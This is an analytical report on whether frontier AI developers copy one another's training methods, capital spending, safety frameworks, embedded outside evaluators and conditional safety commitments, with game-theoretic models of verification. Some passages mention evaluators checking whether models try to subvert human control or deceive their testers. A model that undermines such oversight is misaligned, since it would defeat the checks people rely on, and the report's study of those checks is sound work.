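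These companies probably also learned from o1-preview. OpenAI published charts showing that scores rose with more reinforcement learning and more time to answer, though it kept the method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Knowing that the approach worked could still save a rival months of trying alternatives. DeepSeek's R1 paper credited OpenAI with being first to improve a model by lengthening its reasoning. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek was not herding but learning from a rival's product in a way OpenAI prohibited.

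Developers could also measure the benefits for themselves. DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year and the best non-reasoning models by six. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a similar index and o3 scored 149. A developer that saw gains like these in its own tests had good reason to switch, whatever its rivals did.

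The dates may also make the change look more simultaneous than it was. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that "reasoning" covers several changes that came within a few months of each other: more reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer, and models that write out their reasoning. A company can launch a reasoning model without putting much of its computing power into the new method.

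Anthropic may have copied OpenAI's decision to scale up reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused both changes, Anthropic scaled it up about a year after OpenAI. However, the data are sparse, and a common alternative explanation is that AI agents had begun to speed up Anthropic's research.

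### Do companies copy each other's spending?

The four largest technology companies building AI data centers have all sharply raised their capital spending, which covers chips, buildings and other long-lived assets. The 2025 figures in the table come from company results, and Fitzgerald (2026) compiled the forecasts in *Follow the CAPEX*.

| Company | 2025 spending | 2026 forecast in January | 2026 forecast in July | 2026 forecast in October |
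|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $131 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $91 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $72 billion | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $118 billion | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion |
| Total | $412 billion | Over $640 billion | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion |

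Between January and October, Amazon, Google and Meta raised the midpoints of their forecasts by 10%, 11% and 12%. Rising demand or more expensive chips would affect all three at once, so the similar increases don't show that the companies coordinated. The table also includes only the biggest spenders, which makes the industry look more uniform than it is. Apple, which could afford a similar program, spent only about $13 billion in its 2025 financial year.

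Executives have defended this spending by arguing that caution is riskier. In July 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing." He added that Google could use spare equipment elsewhere. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that the risk was higher for Meta if it built too slowly and missed superintelligence.

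This reasoning can be sound even for a company that ignores its rivals. Suppose a data center costs $100 billion and will bring in $300 billion if demand is strong, but only $40 billion from other uses if demand is weak. If a company thinks strong demand has a 40% chance, its expected revenue is $144 billion, so it should build, even though it will probably lose money. It would break even on average if the chance of strong demand were about 23%.

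Now suppose the company's own research puts the chance at only 10%, but three rivals are building. If they judged demand independently and each decision doubles the odds, the chance rises to 47% and the company builds, which would be herding on information. But if the rivals would often build despite poor forecasts because they fear falling behind, each decision might raise the odds by only a quarter. The chance would then be 18%, and the company should stay out. Pichai's and Zuckerberg's statements suggest that their budgets are closer to this weaker evidence. An executive might still follow the others to avoid being blamed for missing the boom alone.

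The companies also have evidence that outsiders lack, such as signed contracts and customers waiting for capacity. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, found strong demand for AI in the October results of Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Amazon. But some of that demand comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent computing power from several of these companies. A fall in either developer's sales could hurt several of them at once.

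Economists do not appear to have tested whether frontier AI developers' budgets respond to one another. The closest study, Bustamante and Frésard's *Does Firm Investment Respond to Peers' Investment?* (2021), covers American companies in general. They looked at changes in a rival's investment that they could trace to knowledge spreading among companies in its local area. They found that companies invested more when their rivals did, especially in concentrated markets and when the company was small and poorly informed. Frontier AI is a concentrated market, but Google and Microsoft are large and well informed.

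A similar test for AI would need an event that changed one company's spending but not its rivals' prospects. A small example came in October 2026, when Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Amazon and Google left their forecasts unchanged, and Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. There is no sign that the others lowered their forecasts in response, but the cut was only 3% of Microsoft's budget and everyone knew that supply was the reason. A refused building permit for a much larger project would be a better test.

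### What happened when AI shares fell

If the companies were in a cascade, modest bad news should lead at least some of them to rely on their own forecasts again. DeepSeek's R1 seemed to provide such news in January 2025, because it suggested that a good model might need far fewer chips. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day. Within two weeks, Alphabet said it would spend about $75 billion that year and Amazon about $100 billion, both well above their 2024 spending. Both eventually spent more than they had announced.

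That counts against a fragile cascade, but not decisively. Cheaper models can increase demand for chips by making AI worth using for more tasks, so executives may reasonably have seen R1 as good news.

Shares fell again in October and November 2026, when chip stocks lost a quarter of their value, 24/7 Wall St. reported. The four companies had updated their spending forecasts in late October, when chip stocks were already falling. Only Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast, and it did so because of the late deliveries. Amazon and Google said they would spend substantially more in 2027. The four companies' next regular forecasts are due around the end of January 2027 and will be the first since the worst of the decline.

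Even a cut at that point might not show that a cascade had ended. The four companies' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion, by Fitzgerald's count. A company could therefore slow down because it was short of cash, even if it still expected strong demand. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that investors also worried that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction, which would affect every company.

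Continued spending would be equally hard to interpret, because these companies cannot reverse their plans quickly. Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, and another $152 billion in obligations such as leases that had not yet begun. New orders would show a change of plan sooner than total spending would. If a company with cash and many customers waiting cut its orders soon after a rival did, that would be better evidence of copying than an industry-wide slowdown would be.

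### Different choices behind similar budgets

Companies with similar budgets can make very different choices about training. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That limit is about 200 times the number used to train Gopher, but less than outsiders had generally assumed. backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

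Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had guessed that Anthropic used about 10²⁷ operations for Claude Mythos, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*. Kaplan's statement doesn't rule this out, because "most" allows for exceptions and Mythos could be one.

Kaplan attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. An outside estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put the efficiency gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that took 10²⁶ operations one year would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ the next, so a developer with better methods could match a rival that had many more chips. McCandlish, also now at Anthropic, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it cannot see their data (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

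Anthropic also changed how it used its computing power. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index. In the same period, OpenAI tried two approaches with GPT-4.5 and o3. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss, but o3, which had more reinforcement learning, scored 149 to GPT-4.5's 137. OpenAI later made rapid progress in pretraining again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that its loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

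Developers that do only small training runs can still need huge data centers, because they also use chips to serve customers and test new ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which research progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45. In this model, doubling the computing power for experiments with the same researchers speeds up progress by 37%. Two developers could therefore buy the same number of chips but train models of very different sizes.

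Secrecy makes scaling choices hard to copy. McCandlish said developers usually hide how much computing power they use for training because they are competing with one another. A rival that relied on outside estimates to match Anthropic might have bought far more computing power than it needed. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), broke with this secrecy by publishing OpenAI's loss figures, although he acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this would help competitors see where the company stood. Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026) said in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that he was "responding in kind" with Anthropic's figures. Anthropic openly acknowledged following OpenAI, but it copied the disclosure rather than a training method.

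Amazon and Microsoft differ more fundamentally from the others because their chief executives say they are content to let other companies lead at the frontier. Siegler notes that this is easier to say when a company is behind and owns large stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. He says the two companies want to route each customer to a suitable model, whoever made it. Yet Amazon has the largest capital budget of the four. It can match its rivals' spending without relying as heavily on the success of its own models, because it can rent its data centers to whichever developer is ahead.

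## How safety frameworks spread from one developer to the next

Twelve AI developers published safety frameworks between September 2023 and early 2025. Governments had persuaded most of them to promise one by a set date, and a few specialist groups advised on what to write. The frameworks share an outline and cover many of the same risks, but they differ more on what would make a company stop.

Copying is more plausible with safety frameworks than with training methods. A developer can test whether reinforcement learning improves its models, but nobody can measure whether a framework would prevent a catastrophe that has never happened. A company that has to write a framework must therefore rely heavily on other people's judgment.

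### Three sources of similarity

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organizations in the same field become so alike, even when the similarity doesn't make them work better. They gave three reasons:

- Authorities put pressure on them. For example, manufacturers install similar pollution controls because the law requires it.
- They imitate others when they are unsure what to do. Japan's government did this in the late nineteenth century, when it sent officials abroad to study French courts and the British postal system.
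- Their staff share professional norms, which they pick up through similar training and the same networks of colleagues.

DiMaggio and Powell acknowledged that these causes are often hard to separate in practice. Only imitation could count as herding, while a government's demand is a common shock.

### Who published a framework, and when

| Date | Event | Most likely source of similarity |
|---|---|---|
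| September 19, 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | Professional norms |
| December 18, 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | Professional norms and government pressure, perhaps imitation |
| May 17, 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework | Professional norms and an approaching summit |
| May 21, 2024 | Sixteen companies promise frameworks at the Seoul AI summit, and four more join later | Government pressure |
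| Mid-2024 | Naver and Magic publish frameworks | The Seoul promise and professional norms |
| Around February 10–11, 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia publish frameworks | The deadline set in Seoul |
| August 2, 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin to apply | Law |
| January 1, 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | Law |

Anthropic had no earlier framework to imitate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, according to its own report, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic thanked METR, then called ARC Evals, for its help. Anthropic also openly modeled its AI Safety Levels on the US government's biosafety levels, which set stricter laboratory rules for more dangerous germs.

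OpenAI published its framework 90 days after Anthropic's policy came out. It had announced on October 26, five weeks into that period, that it was writing one, so it had time to copy the idea. But the British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park that November. ARC Evals had tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic earlier in the year, so the two companies already had an adviser in common. OpenAI's design differed from Anthropic's because it rated each type of risk separately, from low to critical, while Anthropic assigned a whole model to one level.

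Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul commitments. The summit probably influenced the date more than the content, since a company can hardly write such a document in a week. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) reports that Google DeepMind and two other developers were the only signatories with detailed policies before Seoul.

The evidence for government pressure is much stronger for the companies that followed. In Seoul, they promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies with a framework in September 2024. Seven more published theirs around the Paris deadline, including Meta on February 3. Imitation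 alone would probably have spread the publication dates over the year.

Even with a deadline, only 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, so the practice spread mainly among companies that deal with Western governments and the same few advisers.

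Professional norms also shaped the later frameworks. *A Grading Rubric* credits METR with a crucial role in popularizing the idea of safety frameworks, and METR has published example drafts that companies can adapt. G42, an Emirati company, consulted METR and the French nonprofit SaferAI when it wrote its framework. When two frameworks contain similar clauses, one company may have copied the other, or both may have taken the same advice.

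### Revisions and legal duties

Developers have kept changing their frameworks. Google DeepMind published a second version in February 2025 and a third that September. OpenAI published its second in April 2025. xAI published a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took six. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, including major rewrites in October 2024 and February 2026. The February 2026 rewrite made some of Anthropic's promises depend on what rivals do.

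The law now requires much of what companies once volunteered. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, so their newest model cannot already be at the top of the scale. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

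California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so two developers can obey the law while tolerating very different risks.

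The law may also encourage developers to write vague frameworks. Suppose Alder promises to stop training any model that scores above 60% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, while Birch promises only to consider appropriate measures. If both companies' models score 65% and both continue training, Alder has broken its framework and therefore the law, but Birch probably has not. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law counts as large. The risk to Alder's reputation may therefore matter more than the fine.

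SB 53 also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer, so some very capable models may fall outside the legal duty, although Anthropic can apply its framework to them voluntarily.

### What the frameworks contain

METR's 2025 comparison quotes and classifies the relevant parts of all 12 frameworks. The table covers five developers' frameworks, in the versions in force in December 2025. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

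| Developer | Main risks covered | What triggers stronger safeguards against biological weapons | What happens if safeguards are inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Significant help to people with a basic technical background | Temporary measures; if those fail, withdraw the model and train nothing as capable until security is good enough |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Meaningful help to novices, compared with tools available in 2021 | An internal group recommends more safeguards, but company leaders decide and can accept the remaining risk |
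| Google DeepMind | CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned models | Enough help to people with low or medium resources to add severe expected harm | No outside release until an internal body judges the safeguards adequate |
| Meta | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | The model uniquely enables a scenario that could end in catastrophe | Stop development until adequate safeguards exist |
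| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | Numerical thresholds on set tests | Halt deployment, but no stated condition for halting development |

Several companies use almost the same threshold for biological weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 all ask whether a model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon, and Microsoft asks about someone with a science or engineering education. But companies use different baselines to judge how much a model helps. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, so the standard does not weaken as newer AI models spread. Meta asks what its model *uniquely* enables, which could exclude help that a rival's model already gives.

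Developers have also moved in opposite directions. OpenAI's first framework covered persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. It would have been less likely to do so if it had simply been copying its rivals.

The companies differ on outside review too. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a third party to check about once a year whether the company had followed its own procedures. OpenAI promised independent tests of dangerous capabilities when it judged them warranted and they were available and feasible. Both frameworks provide for outside review, but OpenAI left itself more room to do without it.

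### Did developers copy more than the outline?

METR checked the frameworks for nine common elements:

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Accountability within the company or to outsiders | 12 |
| A plan for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of the model against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
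| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all nine elements in their frameworks, while Cohere had only four. METR originally drew up the list from features that the first three frameworks shared, so those three were bound to do well. The other nine frameworks still contained 62 of a possible 81 elements, or 77%.

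The elements that every company adopted are among the easiest to promise. A plan to update the policy, for example, requires little of the company and leaves it free to change its mind. A condition for halting development could force the company to give up a model that took months to train, and a third of the frameworks don't include one. METR checked whether each element was present but not how firm the promise was, so even the frameworks with all nine may bind their companies only loosely.

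*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the same 12 companies more strictly and gave them much lower scores, from 8% to 35%. It used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks and governs the whole process. Nearly all the companies failed to say in numbers how much risk they would accept or to set thresholds for pausing development.

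Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company could score 52% if it adopted the best practice found in any of the frameworks on every criterion. This is well above the best actual score, so companies had not copied many of the strongest practices in their rivals' frameworks. Copying more of these practices would have improved the frameworks.

The two assessments are not directly comparable, because one counts topics and the other judges the quality of the promises. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledged that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation. Still, in both assessments, companies adopted the common outline more readily than its most demanding parts. The similar outlines do not show that companies mostly copied one another, because the Seoul commitments asked each signatory for thresholds, safeguards and a process for acting on them. Those requests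 would have produced a similar outline even if no company had read another's framework.

Frameworks have also affected what some developers do. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Eight weeks later, OpenAI did much the same for its ChatGPT agent, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had said in June that it expected its coming models to reach the threshold. More capable models probably explain both decisions better than imitation does. Neither company had to cancel a release, so these cases do not show whether developers would follow their frameworks if doing so required a much greater sacrifice.

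### A test from the chemical industry

The chemical industry faced a similar question in the late 1980s. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the main American trade association for chemical manufacturers introduced Responsible Care, a code of conduct for safety and pollution. Every member had to join, but in its early years the program required no outside checks on whether companies followed the code and had no explicit penalties for those that did not.

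Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used US government records of toxic emissions, weighted by how poisonous each chemical was, and estimated how much each plant should emit for its size and line of business. If a plant should emit 100 tons but emits 150, its owner is dirtier than expected, and researchers can track whether the gap closes over time. This lets them compare companies inside and outside the program even if the companies make different products.

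Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. After the program began, members did not improve faster than other companies, and King and Lenox found evidence that they improved more slowly. Their explanation was that a company could join and enjoy the better reputation without paying to change its conduct, because there was no penalty for doing so. Professional norms and pressure from other members were not enough to prevent this.

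Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later compared members' plants with similar plants outside the program in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), and found that joining raised toxic pollution by about 16%. But in another study published that year, they found that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by more than two-thirds. One possible reason for the difference is that an accident can destroy a company's own plant and injure its workers, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on others. A voluntary code may work best where compliance is partly in a company's own interest.

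This would help explain METR's counts. Eleven of the 12 frameworks include protecting models from theft, which also protects the developer's investment. Only eight include a condition for halting development, which mostly protects other people and can lose the developer customers to a rival. The difference is small, and some companies may have left out the halting condition because they were not building models at the frontier.

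The comparison with Responsible Care is limited because the government measured chemical plants' emissions every year, but no such measure exists for a model's risk of causing a catastrophe. The closest equivalent is a developer's test results, and the developer usually runs the tests and decides what to publish. Unlike Responsible Care, SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking their promises, though only promises they wrote themselves. The chemical industry's trade association later required outside certification, and AI developers began to try something similar in 2026.

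### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September 12, 2026 essay on pacing AI development, Amodei also proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would report incidents and check whether the company kept its safety promises. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which he compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks and said that Anthropic would start without waiting for others. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Altman responded that day by making the same pledge for OpenAI.

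Anthropic carried out its pledge on October 15 and OpenAI took a more limited step on November 16:

| Developer | Evaluator | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assess risks across the company | Six people with employee-like access |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert human control | Six people for four months |
| OpenAI | METR | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access to selected versions and records from that run |
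| OpenAI | Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior | Six weeks on site |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Altman answered a specific proposal within hours, which is the clearest sign of imitation in the history of safety commitments. It is weaker evidence of herding, because OpenAI had its own reasons to want outside scrutiny after the Hugging Face breach, and a company gives up less by making a promise if its main rival has made the same one.

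Authorities were also pushing in this direction. In late September, leading AI companies signed an agreement at the White House that Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA signent à la Maison-Blanche un accord "moral" d'autocontrôle* (2026) described as a moral commitment to police themselves. The companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cited this promise alongside Amodei's. OpenAI presented its program as a way to meet the White House agreement and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge, as Mowshowitz pointed out.

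Evaluators had been building the practice for some time before either pledge. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said METR and Apollo Research had tested early and final versions of o3 before its release. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning.

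Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 29, 2026) argued that tests of a finished model come too late, because the Hugging Face breach happened much earlier in development and a dangerous model could do harm inside a company long before its release. Any developer could assess this professional argument for itself. The companies also rely on the same small group of professionals. METR, for example, works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

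The two programs differ more than the pledges did. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). OpenAI limits each evaluator to an agreed task. Under the terms Mowshowitz quoted, Apollo Research may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable.

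Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI had not met Altman's pledge of employee-level access. AI safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI has so far adopted embedded evaluators but not yet all the terms that would make them most useful. It called the arrangement a first phase, so it may still widen access.

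Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain publicly what it could not examine as an essential condition. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the value of such a right. It discloses that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid disclosing information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but outsiders could not check much of the reasoning.

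Gyges objected to the arrangement before it began, arguing that METR was too small and not independent enough, and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Those ties help METR understand how developers work and make it easier for good practices to spread, but they would disqualify many accountants from auditing a company.

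### Who signed the Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Developers that signed promised to disclose known risks and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They also promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format so that people can compare them.

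The promises in the Paris Call go further than the Seoul commitments in some ways, especially on models that a company uses internally. But Technomedia's *Appel de Paris* (2026) noted that the call has no timetable or sanctions, and Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA criticized it for lacking enforcement power. The lack of a timetable may matter most, because the Seoul deadline best explains why so many companies published frameworks when they did.

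The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies as signatories: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The official lists of signatory governments differ. Canada named six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Technomedia reported that the French list had 12 countries, including Kenya but not the United Kingdom or Japan. The declaration was still open to new signatures, which may explain some of the differences.

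Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, although all three had joined the Seoul commitments. The United States and China did not sign either, though the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting. Stanciuc reported only that Google and Meta were absent from the list, so they may have objected to the text or not yet decided. Either way, the signatures of OpenAI and Anthropic did not lead the other frontier developers to sign that day. Mistral signed, although METR had listed it among the companies that had not published the framework they promised in Seoul.

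## Commitments that depend on what rivals do

A developer that holds back while its rivals go ahead may lose customers without making anyone safer. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore made some of their safety promises depend on what other developers do. In 2026 the leaders of four rival developers called for slower progress, and OpenAI paused training at least twice. But by December 5 the developers had announced no agreement on when to slow down, by how much, or how to check that everyone had done so.

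### Two kinds of race

Suppose Alder and Birch each choose whether to race or hold back. The table shows Alder's payoffs in two games. Birch's payoffs are the same with the names swapped.

| Alder | Birch | Alder's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Alder's payoff in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 5 | 2 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |

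In the prisoner's dilemma, Alder does better by racing, whatever Birch does. The same is true of Birch, so both race and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both held back.

In the assurance game, racing alone is less attractive, perhaps because Alder fears causing a catastrophe. Alder prefers to hold back if Birch does and to race if Birch races. With these payoffs, Alder should hold back if it thinks Birch is more than 50% likely to do the same. The example by Choi and colleagues in which the leader keeps 70% of the market is also an assurance game.

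A believable promise is enough to solve an assurance game, because neither company wants to cheat once it trusts the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would like to race ahead while the other keeps its promise.

Public statements seldom reveal which game developers are playing, because in both games a company would refuse to slow down alone and would gladly call on everyone to slow down together. The games differ in what a company would do if it were sure that its rivals had slowed down, and no developer has been in that position yet.

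### Why verification matters

Repeating the game can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each company holds back until it catches the other racing, then races forever. Each period lasts three months, and the discount factor δ is the value of a payoff next quarter relative to the same payoff now.

Holding back forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3 / (1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 in the first quarter and 1 in every later quarter, or 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Restraint lasts if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.5.

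If the cheating goes unseen for four quarters, Alder gets 5 in each of those quarters and 1 after that. Holding back is then worthwhile only if δ⁴ is at least 0.5, so the discount factor δ must be at least 0.84.

A company's discount factor depends on interest rates and on how likely it thinks the race is to end. If Alder thinks there is a 20% chance each quarter that one developer will win permanently, its discount factor is at most 0.8. Restraint could then survive if cheating were detected within three quarters, but not if detection took four. This is a problem for attempts to slow down self-improving AI, because the belief that someone is about to take a permanent lead also makes restraint harder to sustain.

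False alarms can end restraint too. If there is a 10% chance each quarter that one company mistakes the other's ordinary work for cheating, their restraint will last two and a half years on average, even if neither ever cheats.

A rival can see a public release the same day, but a secret training run could go unnoticed for months. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a developer divides its computing power. Rivals could then see if a developer that claimed to be slowing down was moving most of its chips to training.

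Outsiders still need to know that such figures are true, which is one reason Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators that fall. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. But even with access, the evidence can be hard to interpret. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, much of the evidence that Anthropic later removed from the report had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to read it.

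The political communication scholar Dave Karpf objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that monitoring achieves little without penalties. Amodei had compared the evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf pointed out that supervisors have an effect only because the government can punish a bank. In the repeated game, the penalty is that the other company starts racing again. That can deter cheating, but it also punishes the company that kept its word and everyone exposed to the risk.

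A fine for cheating would be better targeted. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if regulators caught every cheater, a fine of more than 2 would make holding back the better choice even if the companies played only once. If regulators caught only half of cheaters, the fine would have to exceed 4.

### Safety policies with conditions

OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025 so that it may adjust its safeguards for a type of risk if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's safeguards would then do less to reduce the overall danger. It must first confirm that the rival has released such a system and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

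Anthropic had put a similar clause in its policy in October 2024, and Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that one developer's security measures are worth much less if others do not adopt them. OpenAI may have copied the idea, but all three companies faced the same competitive problem and could have reached the same conclusion independently.

A conditional clause can discourage cheating, since a rival that drops its safeguards may not keep its advantage for long. But it can also let the least careful developer lower everyone else's standards. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 60%. OpenAI could then block only 80% and still be more protective than the rival. The requirement not to add meaningfully to the risk is supposed to prevent this, but several developers could each judge their own added risk to be small even if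 the combined risk was large.

In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its unilateral commitment, in place since 2023, to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Its new policy separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Time reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

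Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. It added that tests often gave ambiguous results, that governments had become less willing to regulate, and that no company could easily meet the strictest security requirements alone. Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models.

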